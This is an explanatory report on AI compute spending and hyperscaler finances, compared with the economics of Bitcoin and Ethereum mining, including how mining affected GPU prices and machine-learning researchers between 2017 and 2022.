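OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, which is roughly fourfold growth each year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

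Anthropic's spending on computing started lower than OpenAI's but is growing faster, fourfold a year compared with about threefold. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Customers now pay for a good part of this computing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the company's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, so computing costs were almost 60% of revenue. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed that quarter, and the company made an operating loss after a profit earlier in the year. A company whose computing bill quadruples each year can stay close to break-even only if its revenue grows about as fast. Otherwise, investors have to cover the difference.

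Even so, these two companies used only about 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. With xAI and the leading AI groups at Google and Meta included, the share was probably still under half. Much of the rest runs other kinds of machine learning, such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social networks, and some serves smaller AI companies.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic started with a small share of the stock of chips, they can grow faster than chip production for a while by taking a larger share. If they held 20% and their capacity quadrupled each year while the stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that they could grow only as fast as the stock.

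### The hyperscalers' cash flow

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, own most AI chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They pay for chips and buildings years before they earn the money back, so their finances largely determine how fast that capacity can grow.

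A hyperscaler's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in after running costs. Subtracting capital expenditure, the money spent on equipment and buildings, gives free cash flow. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the five companies' capital expenditure had been growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, and that capital expenditure would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, leaving no free cash flow.

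As projected, the five companies' capital spending overtook the money they brought in. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, reports that they spent $556.9 billion on capital projects from January to September and brought in $542.9 billion. Capital spending had never been larger than the money brought in, in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, the companies had a surplus of $143.5 billion.

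Companies' financial positions differ a lot. The capital expenditure figures below come mostly from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, and the free cash flow figures from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). All are in billions of dollars.

| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | −33.5 | 220 |
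| Alphabet (Google) | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

(The capital expenditure of Amazon and Microsoft includes leased equipment, which takes little cash at first.)

Fitzgerald still finds a positive free cash flow of $62 billion for these four companies, down from $209 billion a year earlier. But his total covers the last twelve months, which include the end of 2025, and leaves out Oracle. Some of Alphabet's deficit also has little to do with its own data centres, because the company paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion and built up a stock of TPUs to sell to others.

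To cover the gap, the companies have cut what they return to shareholders and raised money from outside. They bought back $13.6 billion of their own shares in the first nine months of 2026, down from $81.8 billion in the same months of 2025. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bonds since 2017. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling new shares. Alphabet has also promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy in future years, so it could not cut its spending quickly even if demand fell.

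All five companies are still profitable, but their profits don't yet fully reflect the spending, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Google says about 65% of its technical spending goes to servers and networks, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest to data centres, which last from 7 to 40 years. If the same split holds for the roughly $730 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026, and buildings last 20 years on average, that one year's purchases will reduce profits by about $92 billion a year. If servers last only four years, the figure will be over $130 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together currently spend around $90 billion a year on computing. That would roughly cover the $92 billion but leave nothing for electricity or profit, so the hyperscalers need either many other customers or much more revenue from these two.

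They do have other customers. Google's cloud revenue in the third quarter was 103% higher than a year earlier, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% and Amazon's cloud business 39%. Microsoft has contracts for another $677 billion of revenue. (A contract with an AI company is only as reliable as that company's own income, though.)

### How long can spending keep growing?

Money probably won't limit the growth of computing for machine learning over the next year or so. Spending forecasts have so far been too low. The Next Web (2026) reports that analysts' average estimate of AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter, but only because suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. A case study of Anthropic, listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, concluded in August that financing was unlikely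 to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Shortages of memory and packaging may be the immediate obstacle instead. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, an increase of 37%, while Yicai cites an industry forecast of $1.3 trillion, an increase of close to 80%.

Capital expenditure on AI can't keep growing by 70% a year for much longer. Epoch AI put all AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years at 70% would multiply it by 8.4, to about 7% of output in 2030 if the world economy grows by 5% a year in dollars. On the June trends, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure grows by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%, so the ratio of spending to cash flow would rise by 38% a year (1.70/1.23 = 1.38). By the middle of 2028 they would have to borrow or raise nearly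 half of what they spent, and lenders would want to see profits well before then. The credit-rating agency S&P, as Yicai reports, expects six large companies to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029. Recovering by then would require much faster growth in revenue or much slower growth in spending.

If spending stopped rising, the stock of computing power would keep growing, but more slowly. Suppose sales reach 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and spending then stays flat, while performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year. Chipmakers would sell about 50 million in 2027 and 74 million in 2028. The stock would grow 1.9-fold in 2027 and 1.7-fold in 2028, compared with threefold in 2025.

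## Why does mining buy computing hardware, and what limits how much?

Bitcoin miners buy chips because a miner's share of the new coins equals its share of the network's hash rate. More chips don't create more coins, so the coins' value limits what miners can spend as a group. In late November 2026, miners received about $27 million a day, or $10 billion a year, which had to cover electricity and buildings as well as machines. Buyers of AI chips spent six times that yearly amount in the last quarter of 2025.

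### The target and the difficulty

Bitcoin's software expresses the target as a number called the difficulty. The chance that a single attempt wins is about

1 / (difficulty × 2³²).

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion from 27 November. At that difficulty, miners need an average of 6.2 × 10²³ attempts to win a block, about as many as it takes to find a hash that starts with 79 binary zeros. For blocks to arrive every ten minutes, miners must make about 1.04 × 10²¹ attempts a second, or 1,039 exahashes per second (EH/s). Nobody can count the attempts directly, so published hash rates are estimated from the difficulty and how fast blocks arrive.

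After every 2,016 blocks, the software recalculates the difficulty:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days / time the last 2,016 blocks took).

A single adjustment can change the difficulty at most fourfold in either direction (Kılıç and Akar, 2026, *Capital Costs Protect the Network*). The 2,016 blocks before 27 November took 13.0 days, so the difficulty rose by 7.61%. If miners doubled their machines at the start of a 2,016-block period, they would find a block every five minutes for a week. The difficulty would then double, and twice as many machines would produce coins at the original rate.

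Bitmain's Antminer S21 XP, a current mining machine, makes 270 trillion attempts a second and, working alone, would win a block about once every 73 years. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their attempts and regularly pays each miner for its share.

### The block reward and its halving

The winner of a block currently gets 3.125 new coins plus transaction fees. At 144 blocks a day, miners receive 450 new coins daily. The number of new coins per block halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years, and CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) projects the next halving around April 2028. For mining revenue to stay level, the coin's price has to double between halvings, a rise of 19% a year.

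Fees could in principle replace the new coins, but in November they added only 0.61% to what miners received in new coins. Kılıç and Akar found that fees averaged 0.0211 coins per block between July and October 2026, when a coin cost about $72,400. On their own, fees at that level would pay for only about $80 million of mining a year.

### A miner's daily profit

A miner's profit per day, before the cost of the machine, is

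(own hash rate / network hash rate) × coins paid per day × coin price − energy used per day × electricity price.

An S21 XP's revenue on 27 November was (270 TH/s / 1,038,600,000 TH/s) × 452.7 coins × $59,864 = $7.05, where 1 TH/s is a trillion attempts a second. The machine draws 3,645 watts, so it uses 87.5 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost $4.37 at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. That leaves $2.67 after electricity.

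Nine days later, the same machine earned much less. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) reports revenue of $19.04 a day per PH/s (1,000 TH/s) on 6 December. The difficulty had not changed, so this revenue implies a coin price of around $43,700, 27% lower than nine days earlier. The table compares the S21 XP with an older machine at the same electricity price.

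| | Antminer S21 XP | Antminer S19K Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hash rate | 270 TH/s | 120 TH/s |
| Energy per trillion attempts | 13.5 J | 23 J |
| Electricity per day | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Profit on 27 November | $2.67 | −$0.18 |
| Profit on 6 December | $0.77 | −$1.03 |

These figures leave out pool charges, repairs, additional cooling and, more importantly, the purchase price. Kılıç and Akar cite $25.70 per TH/s for the S21 XP, or about $6,900 for the machine. Earning that back would take seven years at the November profit and about 25 years at the December profit.

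Few miners would buy at that price unless they expected the coin to recover. Sellers have apparently had to accept less. According to NewsBTC's *PowerCompute Orders 600 New Bitcoin Miners as Higher Output Meets Lower Revenue* (2026), the small American miner PowerCompute paid about $1 million for 600 Antminers. The new machines should add at least 80,000 TH/s to its hash rate, net of the older machines they replace, so they cost at most about $12.50 per TH/s.

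### Why better chips don't bring more coins

Let R be the daily value of all mining rewards, H the network's hash rate, and c the full daily cost of a unit of hash rate, including the machine. Each unit earns R/H. As long as that is more than c, someone can profit by adding machines, and every addition lowers R/H a little. Entry stops when R/H = c, so

H = R / c, and total spending = H × c = R.

Suppose a new chip halves c. Miners add machines until the hash rate has doubled. The difficulty doubles too, so they still receive 450 coins a day, and they still spend R.

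An individual miner still gains from the new chip, at least for a while. If a miner with 1% of the network's hash rate doubles its own without using more electricity, it gets almost 2% of the coins. Once the other miners have upgraded too, its share falls back to 1%, and a miner that kept its old machines gets half its previous share. PowerCompute mined 35.8% more coins in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but its revenue fell from $2.2 million to $1.9 million because the coins were worth less.

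The economist Gordon Tullock described this kind of contest in 1967. *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021) applies his result to mining and shows that if miners all have the same costs and anyone can enter, their total spending equals the total reward, R. Real miners don't quite meet those conditions. A large miner has a reason to hold back, because each machine it adds reduces the earnings of the machines it already owns. Miners also pay different prices for electricity. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation for Bitcoin's Price* (2025) shows that when costs differ, only the highest-cost miner still running breaks even, while the others make a profit. So in the long run, R is better understood as a ceiling on spending than as an exact prediction.

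Only part of R goes to hardware. Kılıç and Akar estimate that 1 PH/s earned $35.80 a day between July and October 2026 and used $21 to $22 of electricity, including cooling. They assign the remaining $14 to $15 to the cost of machines by assuming that revenue equals cost, so the figure doesn't test the theory. In practice, the remainder also has to pay for staff, buildings and any profit, which suggests that hardware receives at most about 40% of rewards, or $5 billion a year at the prices of those months.

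### Rewards and hash rate since 2020

If free entry works roughly as described, the hash rate should grow with the value of the rewards and the quality of the chips. The 2020 figures below come from *Equilibrium of Blockchain Miners with Dynamic Asset Allocation* (2020).

| | February 2020 | 27 November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New coins per block | 12.5 | 3.125 | 0.25× |
| Coin price | $9,500 | $59,864 | 6.3× |
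| Daily rewards | $17.1 million | $27.1 million | 1.6× |
| Network hash rate | 110 EH/s | 1,039 EH/s | 9.4× |
| Revenue per PH/s per day | $155 | $26 | 0.17× |

Rewards rose by only 60% while the hash rate rose more than ninefold, so most of the growth must have come from cheaper hashing or thinner profits. To separate the two, it helps to know the least efficient machine that can still pay for its electricity:

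break-even J/TH = daily revenue per PH/s / (24 × electricity price per kilowatt-hour).

With electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the most energy a mining machine could use per terahash and still make money fell from about 130 J/TH in 2020 to 22 J/TH in November 2026. The Antminer S9, which uses 98 J/TH, could therefore still make money in 2020, but in November 2026 even the S19K Pro, which uses 23 J/TH, could not.

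Profits shrank as well. In February 2020, an Antminer S17+ cost $2,200 and earned almost $8 a day after electricity, so it would have paid for itself in about nine months if conditions had stayed the same. At November 2026 prices, an S21 XP would have taken seven years. With free entry, both payback times would be close to a machine's useful life, which suggests that there was room for more miners in early 2020 and that there were too many by late 2026.

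We can only roughly estimate how much miners spend on hardware. Harper, Dorey and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* that all Bitcoin machines had a combined capacity of about 1,150 EH/s in August. Buying that capacity at $26 to $30 per TH/s, the prices of the S21 XP and the S17+, would cost $30 to $35 billion. Spread over nearly seven years, that is $4 to $5 billion a year, about what buyers of AI chips spent each week at the end of 2025. The true figure could be higher because this estimate leaves out machines that miners bought after 2020 and have already retired.

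### Lags and overshoots

The hash rate follows the coin's price only loosely. The price peaked at $124,485 on 6 October 2025, but the difficulty kept rising until 29 October, when it reached a record 155.97 trillion. In November the average price fell 15.5% while the average difficulty rose another 2.7%, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025). Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reports that by December, total expenses exceeded revenue at most of the listed miners that one industry publication tracks.

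At the low point in June 2026, bitcoin's price was 53% below its peak, while the mining difficulty was only 20% below its own. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that by 7 November the difficulty had gone 374 days without a new record, longer than after the crash of 2011 or China's mining ban of 2021. 品傳媒's *比特幣挖礦難度上調7.61% 全網算力年減8%、礦工收益壓力擴大* (2026) cites a finding by the data firm Glassnode that the hash rate was 8% lower than a year earlier, the first annual fall since the Chinese ban.

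Most of this delay arises because miners pay for their machines up front. A miner buys a machine only if it expects enough revenue to cover both the machine and its electricity. Once it owns the machine, it makes sense to keep mining as long as the revenue covers the electricity. A fall in the coin's price therefore stops purchases well before it stops mining. Some miners carry on even at a loss because, as *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) points out, they expect the coin to be worth more later.

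Recoveries are slow for a related reason. The price rose 24.5% in August 2026, but the difficulty ended the month 0.3% lower. Harper and colleagues estimated that about 235 EH/s of machines were idle at the time, some because they were unprofitable and others because they were in transit or under repair. When the price recovers, owners can switch many of these back on, which raises the difficulty and takes away part of the gain before anyone needs to order a new machine.

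At December's revenue, a machine breaks even at about 16 J/TH, and the average machine probably can't cover its electricity once cooling is included. Belov reports that difficulty is expected to fall by 6.59% at the next adjustment. That would raise revenue per unit of computing power by 7%, to about $20.40, but an S19K Pro needs $27.60 to cover electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Unless bitcoin's price recovers, more miners will have to switch off.

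### Why machine learning has no fixed reward

Cheaper computing leaves mining's total spending unchanged in the long run, because miners use twice as much computing when its cost halves. Their demand has a price elasticity of exactly one. The elasticity can be higher in machine learning, where a developer with twice the computing power can train a better model or serve twice as many customers, and both may bring in more money. If use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, total spending rises. Bashir, Irwin and colleagues (2022) make the same point about energy in *Sustainable Computing*, writing that training a model with a tenth of the computation saves no energy if developers then train ten times as many models.

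The growth in spending on AI chips fits this but doesn't prove it, because spending rose fastest in 2023, before performance per dollar began to improve. Demand for AI products was growing for other reasons, and nobody knows how much less spending would have grown if chips had not improved.

AI companies also compete with one another, and as in mining, some of what each spends on computing only keeps it level with its rivals. But customers can pay the AI industry as a whole more when its products improve, whereas Bitcoin's rules fix the number of coins. Harper and Farahani (2025), in *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*, report that Bitcoin's weekly average hash rate first passed 1,000 EH/s in September 2025. Fifteen months later, the hash rate was about the same, while the stock of AI computing power had more than doubled.

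### Memory-heavy puzzles and the remaining GPU miners

The reward limits how much miners can spend, and what they buy depends on the puzzle. Bitcoin's puzzle favours ASICs, which only a few companies make. Designers of some other coins chose memory-heavy puzzles because they wanted people to mine with hardware they already owned, so that no small group could control the network.

The amount of memory matters. Litecoin's puzzle uses only 128 kilobytes per attempt, which fits easily on a chip, and companies were selling ASICs for it by 2014. Ethereum's needed a table of at least a gigabyte, which grew over time. Each attempt read 128 bytes from each of 64 unpredictable places in the table, or 8,192 bytes in total. A graphics card that reads 700 gigabytes a second can therefore make at most about 85 million attempts a second, however fast its arithmetic is. An ASIC would need the same memory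 bandwidth, and its maker would have to buy similar memory chips. Bitmain did sell ASICs for Ethereum from 2018, but they had a much smaller advantage over GPUs than Bitcoin's ASICs had. (Monero went further and chose a puzzle built from random programs, which suits ordinary CPUs.)

Kılıç and Akar warn that cheap mining hardware could make attacks easier. When machines cost little compared with the electricity they use, more miners enter. Once fees provide most of the reward, these miners may switch off their machines after each block until enough new fees have built up. An attacker who keeps mining then needs less than half of the total hash rate to overtake them.

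Proof of stake removes the computing race. People who want to add blocks lock up coins as a deposit, and the software chooses among them at random, with odds proportional to their deposits. Anyone who cheats can lose the deposit. Extra chips don't improve the odds, so an ordinary computer is enough. Bashir and colleagues expected a broad switch to proof of stake to remove nearly all of mining's demand for computing. Ethereum, by far the largest coin mined with GPUs, switched in September 2022.

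Ravencoin and Ethereum Classic, which uses a version of Ethereum's old puzzle, are among the better-known coins that people still mine with GPUs. Their rewards limit miners' spending just as Bitcoin's do. Ethereum Classic pays at most about two new coins per block, with a block roughly every 13 seconds, so miners receive less than 14,000 coins a day. Even at $20 a coin, that would be about $100 million a year, or 1% of Bitcoin's rewards. If miners spent all of it on GPUs and nothing on electricity, their purchases for the year would be less than 0.2% of what AI companies bought in the last quarter of 2025.

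## Did miners take graphics cards from machine learning between 2017 and 2022?

Ethereum miners had far more to spend than today's GPU miners. In mid-2021 a coin cost about $2,700 and miners received two new ones about every 13 seconds, or $13 billion a year, more than Bitcoin pays now. Much of that went on graphics cards, the boards that carry a GPU and its memory in a desktop computer. Start-ups and researchers who used the same cards paid more for them and sometimes couldn't get them. The largest AI developers relied mainly on data-centre chips, which were poor value for miners, so mining probably had little effect on them.

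### Two booms in card prices

The price of ether, Ethereum's coin, rose from under $10 at the start of 2017 to over $300 in June. PC Gamer's *Graphics card prices may shoot up again due to Bitcoin's spike* reports that popular mid-priced cards such as AMD's RX 580 more than doubled in price, while Nvidia's GTX 1070 rose from $350 to $500. Market Realist's *NVIDIA, AMD, and Rising Graphics Processing Unit Prices* (2018) reports that both cards peaked at $700 on Amazon, up from $230 for the RX 580.

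Ether reached a record close of $1,396 in January 2018. According to *AnandTech Year in Review 2018* (Smith, 2018), AMD and Nvidia could sell nearly every GPU they made for most of the next three quarters, and the RX 580 sold for $370 against a list price of $229. The boom ended in August, when ether fell below $300. By late November shops were selling the RX 580 for as little as $169. Both companies had raised production to profit from the boom, and the extra GPUs arrived just as demand collapsed.

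The second boom was larger. Ether rose from about $240 in mid-2020 to $4,000 in May 2021. TechRadar's *Ethereum miners spent $15 billion on GPUs in just over one year* puts the average price of a GPU in 2021 at $1,056, about three times the 2019 level. In the summer of 2021, new Nvidia cards resold for between 1.5 and 2.6 times their list price.

### How many cards did miners buy?

Nobody knows exactly how many graphics cards miners bought. Nvidia could not track which gaming cards people bought for mining, according to *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so every published figure is an inference.

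The graphics-market analyst Peddie estimated in *Jon Peddie Research Adds Cryptomining to its Data* that miners bought over three million cards for $776 million in 2017, mostly from AMD. That was about 5% of a market worth more than $15 billion. In *Crypto-mining's half a billion dollar impact on AIB sales*, Peddie estimated that miners and speculators bought 25% of the cards shipped in the first quarter of 2021, or about 700,000 mid-range and high-end cards worth $500 million.

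Peddie's method compares card sales with PC sales. Dedicated miners don't buy a PC for each card, so when sales of cards per PC rise above their usual trend, he attributes the excess to mining. But the method can't distinguish a miner from a gamer who puts a new card into an old PC. Peddie's own firm had noted in *Crypto-currency impact on Add-in Boards* (Dow, 2017) that gamers were replacing cards more often than PCs. People stuck at home in 2020 and 2021 had even more reason to do so, and Peddie concedes that the method had become less precise by then.

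Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* reports a different estimate from Bitpro, a company that trades used GPUs. Bitpro estimates that miners spent $15 billion over 18 months, or about 10% of the supply of discrete GPUs (those separate from the main processor). This doesn't necessarily conflict with Peddie's 25%, which covers a single quarter and leaves out laptops and workstations.

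Ethereum's hash rate gives a rough check on the $15 billion figure. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) records 874 trillion attempts a second in the week before mining ended. In the summer of 2021, a card cost about $17 for every million attempts a second. At that price, cards for the whole network would have cost $14.9 billion, or about $18 billion for the network at its peak a few months before mining ended. Both totals include cards that miners already owned in 2020 and value every card at shortage prices, so $15 billion may be somewhat high, but it is the right order of magnitude. The network was equivalent to between 9 and 15 million recent cards, depending on the model.

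### Did card prices follow the price of ether?

If miners bid for a card until they no longer expect a profit, its price should equal what it will earn:

card price = hash rate × coins earned per unit of hash rate × price of ether × time in use.

Gamers don't choose graphics cards by how much they earn from mining. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, reasoned that miners would buy whichever card gave them the most hash rate per dollar, so only the prices of those cards should follow the price of ether. Shops had sold out, so he used prices from StockX, a resale site that handles only unused cards and checks them before delivery. He regressed daily percentage changes in the prices of four Nvidia cards on those in the price of ether, from 3 June to 1 September 2021, and later extended the data to 4 December.

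| Card | List price | Average resale price | Price per million attempts a second | Rise per 1% rise in ether, to September | Rise per 1% rise in ether, to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,661 | $16.97 | 0.217% (significant) | 0.150% (significant) |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $1,027 | $17.05 | 0.185% (significant) | 0.034% |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $1,103 | $17.85 | 0.053% | 0.034% |
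| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | $2,308 | $19.05 | 0.083% | 0.041% |

Of the four cards, only the two cheapest for mining followed the price of ether, as Wilson predicted. The weaker link in the longer data also makes sense, because Ethereum's developers planned to end mining in the first half of 2022, and a card bought in December had less time to pay for itself.

The evidence is weaker than the pattern suggests, though. Ether's price accounts for only about 8% of the daily variation in the price of the RTX 3080, and 3% for the RTX 3060 Ti. The coefficients for the RTX 3080 and RTX 3090 differ by only about 1.4 standard errors if the estimates are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. Taken literally, the model also predicts that a 1% rise in ether's price raises a card's price by 1%, nearly five times the increase Wilson found. Card prices may have risen less because miners expected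 part of each day's change in ether's price to reverse, or expected more competitors to join when it rose.

More importantly, daily changes can't show how much miners contributed to the price level. Wilson's data on earnings are more useful for that. In early September 2021, an RTX 3080 earned $11.75 a day before electricity costs. At that rate, it would pay for itself in 60 days at the list price and 141 days at the resale price. Miners therefore had good reason to pay more than twice the list price, regardless of what gamers were willing to pay.

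### The pandemic, component shortages and tariffs

Other things also made cards scarce. In 2018, AMD and other companies blamed part of the shortage on a lack of components other than the GPU. In 2021, Peddie found that memory, voltage regulators and other parts had risen in price, some by as much as 70% since the start of the year. People working and playing at home wanted more computers. Resellers used automated programs to buy cards as soon as shops listed them. The United States also charged a 25% tariff on graphics cards from China for much of 2021.

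The tariff can explain only a small part of the increase. Even if buyers had paid all of it, the $699 RTX 3080 would have cost about $874, but it was reselling for $1,661. Component costs are harder to rule out, but makers would normally pass them on in the list price. A resale price more than twice the list price means that buyers wanted many more cards than shops had.

The effect of mining is easier to separate from that of the general chip shortage in the first half of 2022. *The crash in crypto prices may be good news* (Gordon, 2022) reports that an index of GPU prices fell 40% between December and April, and that prices fell another 15% on average in May. By mid-June ether had lost 72% of its value since the start of the year. Sony and Nintendo were still struggling to get enough chips for their games consoles, which aren't used for mining. So graphics cards became much cheaper while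 the chip shortage continued elsewhere, and Digital Trends reported that some new cards were soon selling below list price. The timing suggests that mining accounted for a large part of the premium on graphics cards, but some of the fall in prices may have come from Nvidia and AMD being due to release new generations later that year, which normally makes the old ones cheaper.

### Who went without

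The most direct evidence of harm to AI companies is a 2018 New York Times article, which WRAL TechWire republished. Malong, an image-recognition start-up in Shenzhen, waited an extra four weeks for hardware and paid about 15% more than six months earlier. Its founder, Matt Scott, blamed miners and said the shortage had a tangible effect on the company's research. Matthew Zeiler, who ran a computer-vision start-up in New York, said the price of some of his cards had risen by more than 40% in a year. When he got new GPUs, he couldn't install them for over a month because server racks were also in short supply.

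A start-up that waits four weeks and pays 15% more for graphics cards loses some time and money, but probably doesn't abandon a line of research. Both accounts also come from founders who could see that cards were scarce but not who was buying them.

Radio astronomers, who use graphics cards to search signals from telescopes, had similar problems. In early 2018, the chief scientist of the Berkeley group that searches for extraterrestrial signals had the money for new GPUs but could not find a seller, according to Engadget's *Cryptocurrency mining is hampering the search for alien life* (2018). PBS's *Cryptocurrencies are interfering with the search for ET* adds that some $500 cards had doubled in price, so researchers had budgeted too little for them in their grants. The HERA radio telescope expected to pay about $32,000 extra, according to TechRadar's *Cryptocurrency mining is killing the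 search for alien life*. CoinGeek reported that HERA's lead scientist said the project could "weather it" by using its contingency budget. Much of this coverage repeats interviews from a single BBC story, so it documents only a few cases. University machine learning groups bought the same cards with the same kind of fixed grant, so they must often have had the same problem.

### Why miners left data-centre chips alone

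Hash rate on Ethereum's puzzle depended on memory bandwidth. Data-centre chips have plenty of it, but they were too expensive for miners. Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a mining card built from the same chip design as its A100 data-centre GPU, made 164 million attempts per second at the puzzle. To match the hash rate per dollar of an RTX 3080 at resale prices, a card that fast would have had to cost less than $2,800. An A100 cost several times as much. Buyers of A100s paid for matrix units, large memories and fast links between chips, none of which would have earned a miner more ether.

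Market Realist also reported that the boom of 2017 left high-end GPUs unaffected. But four years later, even the RTX 3090, the most expensive gaming card in Wilson's data, resold for 54% above its list price. Microsoft was also short of GPUs for its data centres in 2018. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the New York Times that products could have been improving faster with more chips. The article attributes the shortage to both AI companies and miners, but growing demand for AI alone could explain Microsoft's shortage.

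A smaller mining boom in 2026 allows a cleaner comparison. It involved Pearl, a coin whose mining puzzle is matrix multiplication. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) examined prices on vast.ai, a GPU rental marketplace. After Pearl mining software became available, the share of budget GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and their median price rose 38%. Prices of H100s and H200s, which few Pearl miners used, rose 15% over the same period. If both groups' prices would otherwise have risen by the same percentage, mining added 38 − 15 = 23 percentage points to the increase for budget GPUs.

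The estimate could be too low, because some researchers who found the budget GPUs taken may have rented H100s instead and raised H100 prices too. For a researcher who used 100 hours of GPU time a month, the whole increase raised the monthly bill from $15 to $21. The study calls the added cost a deadweight loss, but most of it was a transfer from people who rent GPUs to people who own them. The waste was the electricity and the work that researchers couldn't do.

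The same division probably held in 2017–2022. Miners competed with anyone who used gaming cards for machine learning, including many students, academics and small companies. Mining could still have slowed the field indirectly, although no one has measured this effect. A student who couldn't get a card might not have published an idea that a large laboratory would later have used.

### Nvidia's mining limits and mining-only cards

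Nvidia wanted to sell to miners without losing gamers, who would still be buying cards after the boom. It began selling mining-only cards in 2017, and in early 2018 it asked retailers to put gamers first. In February 2021 it introduced CMP, a new line of mining-only cards without video outputs. Nvidia said these cards used GPUs that didn't meet the standard for its gaming cards, so selling them would not reduce the supply for gamers.

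Nvidia also added a limiter to many of its gaming cards that slowed the cards when it detected Ethereum mining, but this had little effect. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* reports that Nvidia accidentally released driver software without the limiter, which spread among miners before the company could withdraw it. Mining programs later bypassed the limiter. AMD added no such limiter and regarded miners as customers too.

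Nvidia earned little from mining-only cards compared with what miners were spending. Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, totals Nvidia's reported sales of these cards in its 2022 financial year at $550 million, about 5% of what Bitpro estimates Ethereum miners spent in a year. Dividing that revenue by typical prices, Xing estimates that Nvidia sold 460,000 to 640,000 cards, though the split between models is a guess.

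Miners had a good reason to prefer gaming cards, which they could sell to gamers when mining stopped being profitable. Mining-only cards were worth little to anyone else. Nvidia had slowed down a basic arithmetic instruction on one of these cards, the CMP 170HX. Xing changed the software to avoid that instruction, which made ordinary 32-bit arithmetic more than 15 times as fast and some language models more than three times as fast. The card still has only 8 gigabytes of memory and exchanges only about 1 gigabyte a second with the rest of the computer, so it can run small models but is nearly useless for training large ones.

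The CMP 170HX is also the only clear case of miners using a data-centre chip design. Xing's scenarios imply sales of 12,000 to 37,000 cards. Nvidia enabled only 70 of the chip's processing units, compared with 108 on an A100, so many of the cards may have used chips with too many defects to sell as A100s. If so, the card did little to reduce the supply of A100s for AI buyers.

### The settlement over mining revenue

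The SEC faulted Nvidia for what it told investors during the first boom. In the second and third quarters of Nvidia's 2018 financial year, both in 2017, its gaming revenue was 52% and 25% higher than a year earlier. Its sales staff, especially in China, reported that miners were behind much of the demand, and internal estimates also indicated that mining was a significant factor. But its quarterly reports mentioned mining only in connection with cards made solely for mining. In the SEC's view, this gave investors the false impression that gaming revenue did not depend much on mining.

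Fortune (2017) reported that Nvidia had made about $150 million from miners in one quarter. That figure presumably covered only the sales the company could identify, since it had no way to count the gaming cards that miners bought. The omission mattered to investors because the price of ether could crash, as it did in 2018, when Nvidia was left with unsold stock. In May 2022 the company agreed to pay $5.5 million without admitting or denying the findings, a trivial sum next to its revenue of $9.7 billion for financial year 2018.

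### What happened to the cards after September 2022

Ethereum switched to proof of stake on 15 September 2022, which ended its demand for mining hardware. Kiffer and colleagues found that, at the peak, at least 41% of Ethereum's former hash rate had moved to other coins. They converted each network's hash rate into its Ethereum equivalent, because the same card runs at different speeds on different puzzles. The hash rate of Ethereum Classic, the largest destination, rose from 50 to 308 trillion attempts a second within about a week.

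The other coins' rewards did not grow to match, so more miners had to share them. Income per attempt soon settled at about an eighth of what Ethereum had paid. Even so, at least 12% of Ethereum's old hash rate was still in use in March 2023. Some miners said on discussion forums that they were betting on the coins' future value or using the cards to heat their homes.

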